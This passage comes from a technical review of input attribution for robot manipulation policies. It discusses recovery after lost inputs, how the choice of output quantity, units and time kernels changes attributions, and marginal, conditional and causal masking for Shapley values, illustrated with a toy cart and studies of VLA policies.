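A robot that loses an input early may still complete the task, even if it doesn't return to its original path. Kim and Park therefore define two kinds of recovery. Functional recovery means that a later input contributes to success after an earlier one is lost, and contributes more than it would have without the loss. Behavioural recovery means that the hand moves back towards its path in the reference run, and does so more than it would have without the later input.

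The cart's second goal reading provides only the first kind of recovery. If the cart loses only the first reading, it stops at 3/4, which still counts as a success. If it loses both, it stops at 1/2 and fails. But the second reading does nothing to bring the cart back to its original path. Losing the first reading puts the cart 1/4 further off that path after the second step, whether or not it receives the second reading.

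The robot often behaved similarly. Kim and Park examined pairs in which losing the earlier input had moved the hand off its path.

| Type of pair | Behavioural recovery | Functional recovery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive interaction | 20.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Negative interaction | 22.9% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Almost no interaction | 50.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

Among pairs with a negative interaction, 62.5% showed functional recovery without behavioural recovery. In this group, the hand's average distance from the reference path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres over the run. Judging the lost input by how far the hand strayed would therefore overestimate its importance for success. The hand returned towards its path most often when the two inputs hardly interacted, so its return is poor evidence that a later input has compensated for an earlier one.

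Kim and Park point out that they compute functional recovery from the same four success rates as the interaction, with all the other blocks intact and the sign reversed. Pairs chosen for their negative interaction are therefore likely to show functional recovery, so its high rate among them is not an independent finding.

### Other policies and real robots

Kim and Park tested a single policy, and policies differ widely in the inputs they need. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of trials on the Object suite. Grant and colleagues found that, also without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of trials on that suite and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, in none. With the correct instruction, all three succeeded in at least 89%. An engineer therefore could not use one policy's credits to decide whether another policy needs its instruction.

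How much each input influences a policy's actions also depends on the setting. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, measured how much the next action changed when they replaced either the images or proprioception with zeros. This requires only three calls to the policy at each moment and no re-runs. For a VLA called X-VLA, the images accounted for 29.6% of the combined change on LIBERO, but about 93% in simulated tasks with a different robot. These figures cover only the next action, so the effects on task success might differ less or more between the two settings.

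All of Kim and Park's runs were in simulation. Suh and colleagues repeated some of their camera tests on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. π0.5 failed in all ten trials when the wrist image was black from the start, but succeeded in nine when the scene image was black. The experiment was small and covered only one task, but the result is consistent with their simulations, in which the policy also depended more on the wrist camera.

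The method also needs a successful run to start from. Kim and Park used one per task, with a fixed starting position, and another successful run might have different phases and different credits. Needing a successful run makes the method awkward for investigating an accident. If the robot dropped the cup with all its inputs intact, restoring inputs one at a time starts and ends with a failure. An investigator could study a successful run of the same task, but the credits would explain why that run succeeded rather than why the robot dropped the cup.

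### Differences between successful runs

Success or failure is a coarse measure of what a robot did. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of three VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, and examined only the runs that still succeeded. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because jerky motion can wear out the arm. When they moved the scene camera, the average jerk of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs on the Spatial suite rose by 35.3% in the median task, and significantly in all ten.

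Two policies can also have similar success rates but move differently. With the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of trials on the same suite and a VLA called VLANeXt in 68.0%. Yet jerk rose by 24.1% in π0.5's successful runs and by only 3.2% in VLANeXt's. In one successful run, π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again. Kim and Park's method would score that run the same as one without the drop.

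Failures also differ, sometimes in ways that matter more. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 seldom succeeded when its wrist image was black or frozen from the start, but it displaced other objects by more than two centimetres in 5.3% of runs with a black image and 42.7% with a frozen one. With a black scene image, the real arm touched something it should not have in two of its nine successful runs. An analyst could keep IMPACT-VLA's re-runs and Shapley formula but replace success with contact force or displaced objects as the value, and the same inputs might then receive very different credits.

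## Which quantity should be computed from a trajectory

Kim and Park chose task success as their output functional. Every analyst must choose an output functional before applying any attribution method. For the cart, this choice alone can change the attribution from an even split between two inputs to almost all the credit for one of them.

### Five quantities from the same runs

Suppose the cart's start x₀ and goal g, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, are also normally distributed. The table shows the Hoeffding decomposition of the variance of five quantities.

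| Quantity | Formula | Goal alone | Start alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (g − x₀)/2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Total displacement | 7(g − x₀)/8 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Effort (sum of squared actions) | 21(g − x₀)²/64 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Final position | (7g + x₀)/8 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Success (stopping within 0.1 of the goal) | g − x₀ between −0.8 and 0.8 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

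The variance-based analysis already gave the shares for the first action and the final position. The total displacement is a multiple of the first action, so it has the same shares. The effort is the sum of the squared actions, (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64)(g − x₀)², and the constant factor does not affect the shares. Expanding (g − x₀)² gives g² + x₀² − 2gx₀. With normal inputs, these three terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 2, 2 and 4, so the joint term accounts for half of the total variance.

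The cart stops at an eighth of its initial distance from the goal, so it succeeds, stopping within 0.1 of the goal, if it started within 0.8. This happens in 43% of runs. Knowing only the goal gives little information about the initial distance, and each input's separate share, calculated by numerical integration, is 9%.

The shares for effort and success also depend on the shape of the input distributions. If the start and the goal are uniformly distributed with the same variance, each accounts for only 14% of the effort and their interaction for 71%. The other three rows depend only on the variances.

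The goal's share is 50% for the total displacement and 98% for the final position only because displacement is measured from the cart's starting point and position from a fixed mark on the track. Robot policies differ in the same way. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) describes a policy that outputs changes in the hand's position and orientation, while other policies output target positions. If the cart's policy output target positions, its third action would be (7g + x₀)/8 instead of (g − x₀)/8, and the goal's share would be 98% instead of 50%, although the cart would move exactly as before.

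### A velocity and its components

A single action with several components can cause the same trouble. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, study the outputs Y₁ = X₁ cos X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ sin X₂. These could be the eastward and northward velocities of a vehicle with speed X₁ and heading X₂. The speed is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and the heading between 0 and 90 degrees.

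Averaging the eastward velocity over the heading leaves 2X₁/π, with a variance of 3.38, and averaging it over the speed leaves 5 cos X₂, with a variance of 2.37. The total variance is 6.53, so the first-order indices are about 0.52 for speed and 0.36 for heading, and the remaining 0.12 is due to their interaction. The northward velocity has the same indices. Judged by either component, both inputs seem to matter, speed rather more, but the length of the velocity vector depends only on X₁ and its direction only on X₂. An engineer should therefore give speed all the credit when studying how hard the vehicle might hit a wall, and heading all the credit when studying which wall it will hit.

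To get one index per input for the whole vector, Gamboa and colleagues start from a general formula:

S(M) = Tr(M C) / Tr(M Σ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, C is the covariance matrix of the part due to one input alone, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix M sets the weights. They recommend the identity matrix, which weights every output equally. The index is then the sum of the variances due to the input, divided by the sum of the total variances. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013) point out in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* that it does not depend on the covariances between outputs. For the vehicle, it is again 0.52 for speed and 0.36 for heading.

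The argument for equal weights is that the index should not depend on which way the axes point. Suppose we turn the vehicle's axes by 45 degrees, so that one lies along the average heading. Speed now accounts for 96% of the variance of the forward component and none of the variance of the sideways component, while heading accounts for 3% of the forward variance and 75% of the sideways variance. Adding up the variances over both components still gives 0.52 for speed and 0.36 for heading, because turning the axes does not change the trace of a covariance matrix.

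No other fixed weighting has this property. Only the symmetric part of M matters, because covariance matrices are symmetric, so we can assume M is symmetric. Some rotation of the axes then makes M diagonal, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and by assumption rotation leaves the index unchanged. Suppose the first two outputs are two independent inputs, each with variance 1. The first input's index is then λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). Rotating by another 90 degrees swaps the two outputs, apart from a sign, and changes this expression to λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). The index must stay the same, so λ₁ = λ₂. The same argument applies to every other pair of outputs, so all the weights must be equal.

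### Metres, radians and gripper commands

Equal weights keep the index unchanged under a change of axes, but not under a change of units. For example, if the outputs are aX₁ and X₂, where the inputs X₁ and X₂ are independent with variance 1, the first input's index is a²/(a² + 1). (The preprint gives a/(a² + 1), which must be a slip, since the two indices would then not add up to 1.) If both outputs are in metres and a is 1, the index is 0.50. Converting the first output to centimetres changes a to 100 and raises the index to 0.9999.

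A robot's action mixes metres, radians and gripper commands, so the share of the summed variance that comes from each component depends heavily on the units. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, one unit of the policy's output stands for 0.05 metres or 0.5 radians, and the gripper command is −1 or 1. Suppose the hand's displacement along one axis has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, its rotation has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, and the gripper is open half the time. Displacement then contributes about 0.04% of the summed variance if the movements are measured in metres and radians, but about 13% if they are measured in the policy's output units.

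| Units | Displacement | Rotation | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.04% | 1% | 99% |
| Centimetres and degrees | 11% | 87% | 3% |
| Millimetres and radians | 99.7% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| The policy's own units | 13% | 3% | 83% |

If the scene camera determined the displacement and the wrist camera the rotation, the choice of units could decide which camera received the larger attribution. The scalar that Zhao and colleagues differentiate, the average action projected onto its own direction, also depends on the units. An action of 2 centimetres and 0.1 radians points almost entirely along the rotation if displacement is measured in metres, but along the displacement if it is measured in millimetres.

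Geometry does not determine how to weigh a turn against a shift. *The Token Is a Group Element* (2026) proves that no standard measure of the size of a small rigid motion, combining shift and turn, is the same in every coordinate frame. For example, a turn of 0.1 radians about the wrist does not shift the wrist, but it shifts a point 10 centimetres away by 1 centimetre and a point a metre away by 10 centimetres. According to *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance* (2016), combining distances in position and orientation requires scaling factors, and in one common approximation people set the scale empirically to suit the application.

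A sensible way to weight shifts against turns is to pick a point that matters for the task, such as the fingertips, and measure how far each shift or turn moves that point. Kim and Choi did something similar when they weighted each joint by how far it moved the hand. This method still leaves out the gripper's opening, which matters greatly near an object to be grasped, such as a cup, and hardly at all elsewhere.

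Normalising the actions hides this choice but does not remove it. A common scheme maps the 1st and 99th percentiles of each action component in the training data to −1 and 1. *FAN* (2026) notes that these statistics define the policy's coordinate system for actions, and *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) adds that the same physical action can have different normalised values in different datasets. A shift of 2 centimetres becomes 0.4 if the range is ±5 centimetres, but 0.2 if it is ±10, and the variance of that component then counts for a quarter as much. Recomputing the statistics from new data could therefore change an attribution without changing how the robot moves.

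*VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training VLAs, can also normalise each step of an action chunk separately, because predicted displacements can vary much more at some steps than at others. Normalising this way gives every step the same variance, and so the same weight. For the cart's three positions, the goal's share would then be the plain average, 0.79, instead of the variance-weighted average, 0.83.

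Gamboa and colleagues also derive an index that does not depend on units. For k outputs it is Tr(Σ⁻¹C)/k, and for the outputs aX₁ and X₂ it equals 0.5 whatever the value of a. Rotating the axes does not change it either. This does not contradict the proof, because the index's weights come from the data instead of being fixed in advance. They still prefer the first index, because the inverse of Σ can be hard to estimate and because, in one of their examples, the second index was 1/4 for both inputs however strongly they interacted in one of the outputs. For the cart, Σ has no inverse at all, because the three actions are multiples of one another. In a real action chunk, where successive actions are nearly alike, the slight differences between them would count as much as the main movement.

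For most purposes it is better to keep the components separate, because combining them requires choosing how much a radian counts relative to a metre. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* kept translation, rotation and gripper opening separate for this reason, although three results per input take longer to read than one.

### Combining the moments of a run

Attributing a trajectory also requires weighing one moment against another. Gamboa and colleagues simulate a mass on a spring for 40 seconds and record its position at 800 moments. They vary the mass, the stiffness of the spring, the damping and the initial stretch. The ranking of these inputs changes so often over time that a plot of the separate indices for each moment is hard to read. Combined across all moments, the first-order indices are 0.21 for stiffness, 0.08 for mass, 0.06 for initial stretch and 0.002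 for damping. They consider this ranking clear, but the confidence intervals for mass and initial stretch overlap. The four indices add up to only 0.35, so most of the variance comes from interactions between the inputs.

An engineer worried about overstretching the spring would rank the inputs differently. The mass starts at rest and damping only removes energy, so its greatest displacement from equilibrium equals the initial stretch. The initial stretch therefore accounts for all the variation in greatest displacement, although it ranks third for the whole trajectory.

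Another way to condense a sequence is to keep only its net result. *MVP-LAM* (2026) adds up the six motion components over several steps and keeps the last gripper command, which makes sequences of different lengths comparable. It uses these seven numbers to test learned representations of actions, but an analyst could also attribute them to inputs. An input that makes the hand swerve around an obstacle and return would then get almost no credit.

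Langbein and colleagues offer a general framework for such choices, in which an attribution is built from three operators. The masking operator determines how to handle inputs treated as missing. The behaviour operator selects the quantity to explain, such as the output, its variance or its error, and combines the points in time. The interaction operator assigns joint effects to no individual input, splits them equally among the inputs involved, as in the Shapley value, or assigns them in full to each of those inputs. First-order and total Sobol indices, for example, both explain the variance and differ only in the interaction operator.

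The behaviour operator combines moments through a kernel K(t, s), the weight that the effect at time s has in the explanation for time t. If an input's effect on the output at time s is φ(s), its weighted effect at time t is

φ_K(t) = ∫ K(t, s) φ(s) ds.

The identity kernel keeps every moment separate. A smoothing kernel such as exp(−|t − s|/ℓ) spreads each effect over nearby moments, and ℓ sets how far. A causal kernel uses the same weights but only for moments at or after s.

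Suppose an obstacle sensor changes the second of three actions by 1 and leaves the others alone. A smoothing kernel that gives neighbouring steps half weight turns the effects 0, 1, 0 into 0.5, 1, 0.5, crediting the sensor with part of an action taken before it triggered. Langbein and colleagues show the same fault in a simulated market price that responds to a pulse between half an hour and one hour after the start. The smoothing kernel gives the pulse credit before it occurs. They recommend causal kernels for such events, but in the sensor example a causal kernel gives 0, 1, 0.5, which still credits the sensor with a change in the third action that did not happen. If a sensor reading has lasting consequences for a robot, re-running the task will reveal them directly, so the identity kernel is the safer choice.

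### When the ranking depends on the kernel

Langbein and colleagues rank the inputs over a whole run by adding up the weighted effects over t. The total is ∫ w(s) φ(s) ds, where w(s) = ∫ K(t, s) dt, so the kernel only determines how much each moment counts. If one input has at least as large an effect as another at every moment, it therefore ranks at least as high under any kernel without negative weights. For Shapley values, the first input must also add at least as much as the second to every group of the remaining inputs.

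The condition is strict. The main synthetic example is a patient's blood reading over 24 hours, with a declining trend, a shock at hour 10 and a deterioration at hour 18, each controlled by one input. Langbein and colleagues say the condition holds here, but their own formula contradicts this. For the patient they use to test their estimates, the effect at hour 10 is 0.4 for the shock and 0.04 for the trend. The ranking stayed the same under the three kernels they tried because the total effects were far apart: about 1.5 for the trend, 1.0 for the shock and 0.5 for the deterioration. A kernel concentrated on hour 18 would rank the deterioration first.

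When the quantity is a variance, an input that contributes more than another at every step can still contribute less over the whole trajectory. Let A and B be independent inputs with variance 1. A shifts a robot's hand by A at the first step and by −A at the second, while B shifts it by B/2 at both. At each step, A contributes a variance of 1 and B contributes 1/4. The identity kernel sums these variances over the steps, giving 2 for A and 1/2 for B. A constant kernel also counts the covariance between the steps, which gives the variance of the summed shifts. A's two shifts cancel and B's add up, so A contributes 0 and B contributes 1. In the patient example, Langbein and colleagues found a milder reversal, in which weighting by the correlation between moments moved the deterioration ahead of the shock.

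They say the constant kernel reproduces the indices of Gamboa and colleagues and of Alexanderian and colleagues, but both indices leave out the covariances between moments, which corresponds to the identity kernel. The difference is small for the cart's positions, where the goal's share is 0.83 without the covariances and 0.86 with them, but it could change how the inputs rank for a hand that moves out and back.

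### Tests on forecasts

To test their framework on forecasts, Langbein and colleagues first fitted four kinds of model to data from the patient formula, where the true effects are known. With 10,000 examples, the three nonlinear models recovered the effects of single inputs with errors of about 2% to 6%. Their errors for the one joint effect, which accounts for only 2.4% of the variance, were 16% to 37%. The linear model missed the joint effect entirely.

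In the next example, a model predicts how much a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index will move in each of 78 five-minute intervals of a trading day. Its inputs are six facts known before the market opens, including the previous day's volatility index and whether the day has a major economic announcement. Langbein and colleagues examine 13 July 2022, when the US Federal Reserve published its Beige Book, a report on economic conditions, at 14:00. With the identity kernel, the effects were noisy, although the announcement's effect spiked at 14:00. With a causal kernel, the announcement's effect rose at 14:00 and then faded. Before 14:00, the announcement and the volatility index partly duplicated each other, and afterwards each strengthened the other's effect. A single interaction value for the whole day would have averaged out this change.

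However, the spike may not come from the Beige Book. The announcement input marks days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation figures or employment figures, but not Beige Book releases. The Federal Reserve publishes its meeting decisions at 14:00, so the model may have learned the spike from those days. The input marked 13 July because of an inflation figure, which was published before the market opened. The causal kernel makes the curve look more like the response to an event at 14:00 but does not test whether there was one. The model also explained only 12% of the variance on days outside its training data, once the usual daily pattern was subtracted.

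The electricity example compares the demand of one French household with that of Great Britain. The previous day's average use had the largest total effect for the household, and the month and season did for the country. With the identity kernel, the household's effects peaked in the morning and evening, and the national effects varied over the day. Langbein and colleagues then weighted the times of day by how strongly demand at one time correlates with demand at another. The household's peaks merged into a broad rise, and the national curves became almost flat. Langbein and colleagues conclude that a national grid should plan its reserves by the day rather than the hour.

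The flat curves only weakly support this, because national demand is strongly correlated across the whole day and the kernel therefore replaces the effect at every half-hour with nearly the same average. The cart's three actions are perfectly correlated, so if it starts at 0 with its goal at 1, the kernel replaces the goal's effects of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 with their average, 7/24, at every step. A grid operator who needs enough power at six in the evening should look at the effect at each half-hour separately.

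None of these tests involves a policy. A forecasting model produces its whole curve from inputs fixed at the start of the day, and the curve does not change those inputs. Langbein and colleagues leave inputs that vary over time for future work. Their framework could describe a single action chunk, or a whole rollout as a function of its starting conditions, but it does not yet cover a camera image that goes missing halfway through a task.

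### Matching the quantity to the question

A single action suits questions about the policy alone, such as how it reacts to a faulty joint sensor, because a change in the final position would also reflect friction and later corrections.

The variance of the whole trajectory is useful for explaining why runs differ, for instance when deciding which properties of a robot to measure more precisely before building a simulator. It uses every moment, so it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of time. However, it does not distinguish a harmless detour from a dangerous one of the same size.

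Effort, jerk and peak force are better for questions about energy, wear and safety. They need their own analysis because their credits cannot be derived from the credits for individual actions. Langbein and colleagues note that averaging the explanations of individual moments is the same as explaining the average output, but that this does not hold for a maximum or a quantile. It does not hold for effort either. The cart's goal and start have no joint effect on any action, yet half the variance in effort comes from their interaction.

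The final position is a natural choice when the task is to place an object, because it ignores the route the hand took. The analyst still has to specify the reference point. The cart's final position is (x₀ − g)/8 when measured from the goal instead of a fixed mark, and the start and the goal receive equal credit for it.

Task success is the best quantity for testing whether a robot can do without an input, because it is usually what the robot's owner cares about. It also avoids the problem of units, but it is coarse, and its threshold creates interactions between inputs. When nearly every run succeeds, a continuous measure such as distance from the goal can show differences between inputs that the success rate does not.

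All of these are single numbers, and the first-order indices built on them reflect only changes in the average. *Sensitivity analysis in general metric spaces* (Gamboa, Klein and colleagues, 2021) describes indices that compare whole distributions. They measure, for every threshold t, how much an input affects the probability that the output is at most t. The cart's speed setting has a first-order Sobol index of zero, but its index of this kind would be positive because large actions are more common at the fast setting.

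They add that different choices can lead to very different indices, that the choice should follow from the practitioner's aim, and that several indices can be computed from the same model runs. This reuse matters for robots, because rollouts take far longer than calculations such as summing squared actions. An analyst who records the actions, positions and contact forces of every run can compute several of these quantities afterwards, and differences between the results can be informative. For example, the goal accounts for 98% of the variance in where the cart stops but only 9% of the variance in whether it succeeds, because the goal largely determines the destination, while success depends on how far away the cart started.

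## What should stand in for a removed input

When an analyst masks the cart's position reading, the replacement value can determine whether the position gets any credit. There are four main options for this value.

| Masking | Stand-in for the missing input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed value, such as zero or a grey image | Why does this action differ from the action at one reference input? |
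| Marginal | A random value from the input's usual range, whatever the other inputs are | How would the action change if only this reading changed? |
| Conditional | A random value from situations that match the known inputs | What action would we expect if we knew only some of the inputs? |
| Causal | A random value from the situations that would follow if someone set the known inputs by hand | How would the action change if someone changed this part of the world? |

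### One action of the cart

Let the goal be at 1 and the cart at 0, so the action is 0.5. Starts and goals are again normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation is now 0.8, so the cart usually starts close to its goal.

With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the goal gets a credit of 0.5 and the position gets zero. If the cart's parking place is at −1, the analyst could reasonably use −1 as the baseline for the position instead. The goal still gets 0.5, but the position now gets −0.5, because the action at this baseline is already 0.5.

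Marginal masking removes the need to pick one reference. It amounts to averaging over many baselines, as Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, point out. Conditional masking averages only over values that fit the known inputs. The two methods give these average actions:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
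| None | 0 | 0 |
| Goal only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Position only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The columns differ only in the second row. Marginal masking draws the cart's position without regard to the goal, so the average position is 0 and the average action is 0.5. Conditional masking draws the position given the goal. With the goal at 1, the average position is 0.8, so the average action is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1.

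With marginal masking, the goal adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so it gets all the credit. With conditional masking, the goal adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.3. The position adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.2.

Whether to credit the position with that 0.2 depends on what we want to know. If we want to know why the move was so large, the position is a good part of the answer. When the goal is at 1, the cart usually starts near 0.8 and moves by about 0.1, but this time it moved five times as far because it started at 0. But if we want to know how the policy arrived at 0.5, the position contributed nothing, because its reading was already the average and replacing it with that average would leave the action unchanged.

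Conditional masking can even credit an input that the policy ignores, as with the distance on the road signs. If the action is g/2 and the goal and the cart are both at 1, the goal again gets 0.3 and the position 0.2. The position gets credit because a cart at 1 suggests a goal near 0.8, even though unplugging the position sensor would not change what the cart does.

### Changing a reading or changing the world

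Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that conditional masking is wrong in principle. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as the cart's position, from the number that enters the program. Overwriting one of these numbers leaves the others unchanged. Marginal masking therefore describes a real intervention on the program, and the analyst can use it without knowing what causes what in the world.

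Their experiments add little to this argument. They tested both kinds of masking on linear models and defined the correct credit as an input's weight times its distance from its mean. Marginal masking gives this number for any linear model, apart from sampling error, so the tests were almost certain to favor it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses causal masking, which models interventions on the world. In its example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Marginal masking gives a 13-degree day the same explanation in autumn and winter, although 13 degrees is warm for winter. Causal masking can give the season credit, because changing the season would change the temperature. If the model used only the season, the temperature would get no credit, because heating the air does not change the season. Conditional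 masking does not account for which variable causes the other, because it uses only their correlation.

For the cart, the same correlation of 0.8 could have at least three causes.

| Why starts and goals are close | Causal credit for the goal | Causal credit for the position |
|---|---|---|
| Someone parks the cart near its next goal | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The user picks a goal near the cart | 0.5 | 0 |
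| Both are near the same workbench | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first case, moving the goal to 1 would also move the starting position to about 0.8. Heskes and colleagues split an input's credit into a direct effect, with the other inputs' distribution unchanged, and an indirect effect, which comes from the change in that distribution. The goal's direct effect is 0.5 and its indirect effect is −0.2. In the other two cases, moving the goal would not change the starting position. The starting position could have an indirect effect in the second case, but it has none in this example because a start at 0 leaves the expected goal at 0.

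Marginal and causal masking both represent interventions, so the choice between them is practical and depends on the question. Marginal masking suits a question about a faulty position sensor, while causal masking suits one about moving the goal. Usage is unsettled. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

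### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared marginal and causal masking on a real robot. The policy controlled a small arm that had to turn a lever from one random angle to another. It received eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs were a movement for each of the three joints and a number whose sign determined whether the gripper opened or closed.

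After training the policy in two simulators, they ran it 15 times on the real arm. They explained three moments from two of these runs and took the stand-in values from the other 13. They computed the marginal credits with KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP package, and the causal credits with a modified version called causal SHAP, which requires the analyst to list the features in causal order. They put the target angle first, then the three joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

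At the first moment, the arm was pushing the lever with its gripper closed. Both methods gave the gripper opening the least credit for the joint movements, and they gave similar credit to the lever's current and target angles. But causal SHAP gave more credit than KernelSHAP to the joint angles and less to the distances.

At the second moment, the gripper was closing on the lever. Causal SHAP again gave more credit to the joint angles and less to the distances than KernelSHAP did, with a few exceptions, such as one joint angle that got more credit for the wrist movement from KernelSHAP. Causal SHAP also gave the lever's angle the lowest credit overall. Remman and colleagues found this curious, because grasping the lever requires information about where it is. They suspected that some of its credit had gone to features earlier in the order.

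The shift was clearest at the third moment, when the arm was pulling the lever. Under KernelSHAP, the two distances received more than half of the total absolute credit for three of the four actions. Under causal SHAP, some of that credit again moved to the joint angles.

Remman and colleagues preferred the causal version because it agreed better with intuition. They reasoned that the policy moves the joints, and it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. They relied on intuition alone and did not change any readings to see how the arm would respond. The shift is also largely what the chosen order would produce, because Causal SHAP credits a feature for its effects on later features, and the joint angles came before the distances.

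The researchers themselves had doubts about the order. The target angle does not influence any other feature, but the software required them to include it in the order, so they put it first and trusted the algorithm to find no influence. Its credit was indeed about the same under both methods. The software also forced them to assume that the joint angles influence the gripper opening, which they knew might be false.

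A more serious problem, which the paper does not mention, is that the arm cannot affect the lever's angle before touching it. Until then, the angle affects the arm, because the policy steers the arm to wherever the lever is. The chosen order therefore reversed cause and effect at the moment of grasping, which may be why the lever's angle got so little credit. A correct order for this task would have to change during the run.

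### Readings that overlap

The joint angles and distances in the lever task overlapped because both describe where the arm is. A camera image would have added a third description. Marginal masking can combine the image of a raised arm with the joint angles of a lowered one, which no real robot would record. Conditional masking avoids this, but it can't show which of the overlapping readings the policy uses. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out that two models with the same outputs on all realistic data always get the same conditional credits, which they count as an advantage.

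For a robot it can be a drawback, because overlapping readings may stop agreeing in a new setting. *Adapt3R* (2025) describes policies that convert camera images into a three-dimensional picture centred on the robot's hand, which already contains much of the information in the joint readings. With one training algorithm, policies succeeded in 91.2% of LIBERO trials when trained with joint readings and 91.6% when trained without them. After a large change in the camera's position, the success rates were 76.0% with joint readings and 45.2% without.

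Joint readings can also make a policy perform worse. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found that policies given these readings relied on them too much and tended to repeat the movements from training. When the height in the task differed from training, the average success rate in real-world tests was 0% with the readings and 85% without them. An engineer would want an attribution to reveal this reliance before moving the robot to a new table.

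The closed loop makes the overlap stronger. Suppose again that the cart's start and goal are independent. The correlation between the goal and the cart's current position is 0 at the first step, but it rises to 0.71 at the second and 0.95 at the third because the policy keeps moving the cart towards the goal. Conditional masking at the third step would therefore draw positions close to the goal, but only because of the policy's first two actions. Retraining the policy to approach more slowly would change these draws, and therefore the credits, even where the old and new policies choose the same action.

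### Sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs

Variance-based methods have the same problem. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), when inputs depend on one another, the Hoeffding decomposition is no longer unique and a Sobol index is no longer the percentage of variance that an input explains. The formulas for the first-order and total indices still give numbers, as they do for the cart's first action.

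| Correlation of start and goal | First-order index of each | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The policy is the same in every row and has no interaction between the goal and position. With independent inputs, a total index far above the first-order index would indicate interaction. Here such a gap means only that the goal and position usually cancel, so neither predicts the action well without the other. With a correlation of −0.8, the first-order indices add up to 1.8 because each input carries much of the other's information.

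These total indices use conditional replacement. When the correlation is 0.8, replacing the goal with an unrelated one instead gives an index of 2.5, or 250% of the action's variance, because the new goals are often much further from the cart than real ones.

Conditional replacement can have the opposite fault, understating the importance of correlated inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider a model that adds up ten weighted inputs. Raising the correlation between two of them from 0 to 0.9 cuts the importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights stay the same. This happens because each is nearly redundant once the other is known. A robot's camera and joint sensors could likewise both look dispensable even though the robot needs at least one of them.

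Shapley effects divide the variance among the inputs by the Shapley formula, so they add up to 1. The cart's goal and position get 0.5 each in every row of the table. But *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) explains that these effects mix what the model does with an input and what that input reveals about the others.

Grouping inputs saves model runs and also helps when inputs are dependent. The analyst could treat the camera image and joint readings as one block and the instruction as another. If the instructions are assigned at random, the two blocks are independent at the start of a run, so the variance divides cleanly between them. As with any grouping, the result doesn't show how much each input within a block contributes.

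For inputs that vary over time, Grandjacques, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices*, condition on an input's whole past. Their application is heat exchange inside a building, where an input may take time to have an effect. The index of an input X at time t is

Sₜ = Var(E[Yₜ | X₀, …, Xₜ]) / Var(Yₜ),

the share of the output's variance that the full history of X explains. To estimate it, they assume that all inputs are normally distributed and split each of the others into a part that the history of X predicts and an independent remainder. They then run the model twice with the same history and predicted part but a fresh remainder. The covariance of the two outputs, divided by the output's variance, is the index.

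Conditioning on the past greatly changes the result for the cart. If the start and goal are independent, the cart's position at the second step explains none of the variance in the second action, because (g + x₀)/2 gives no information about g − x₀. But the first two positions together explain all of it, because they determine the goal. The resulting index of 1 measures how much can be inferred from the position's history. It does not mean the policy can do without the goal reading, since the policy reads only the current position and the goal. An input's history is easier to interpret in a building, because the weather does not respond to the heating.

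### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to baseline and marginal masking is that they feed a model inputs unlike any in its training data. This is harmless for the cart, because its formula holds everywhere, but a neural network may give erratic outputs on such inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a regression model of Boston house prices. On a scale where the average price is 22.5, the model predicted 6.0 for one house, yet the house's tax rate received a SHAP credit of 448. One of the predictions used to compute this credit was about −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the severity depends on the model.

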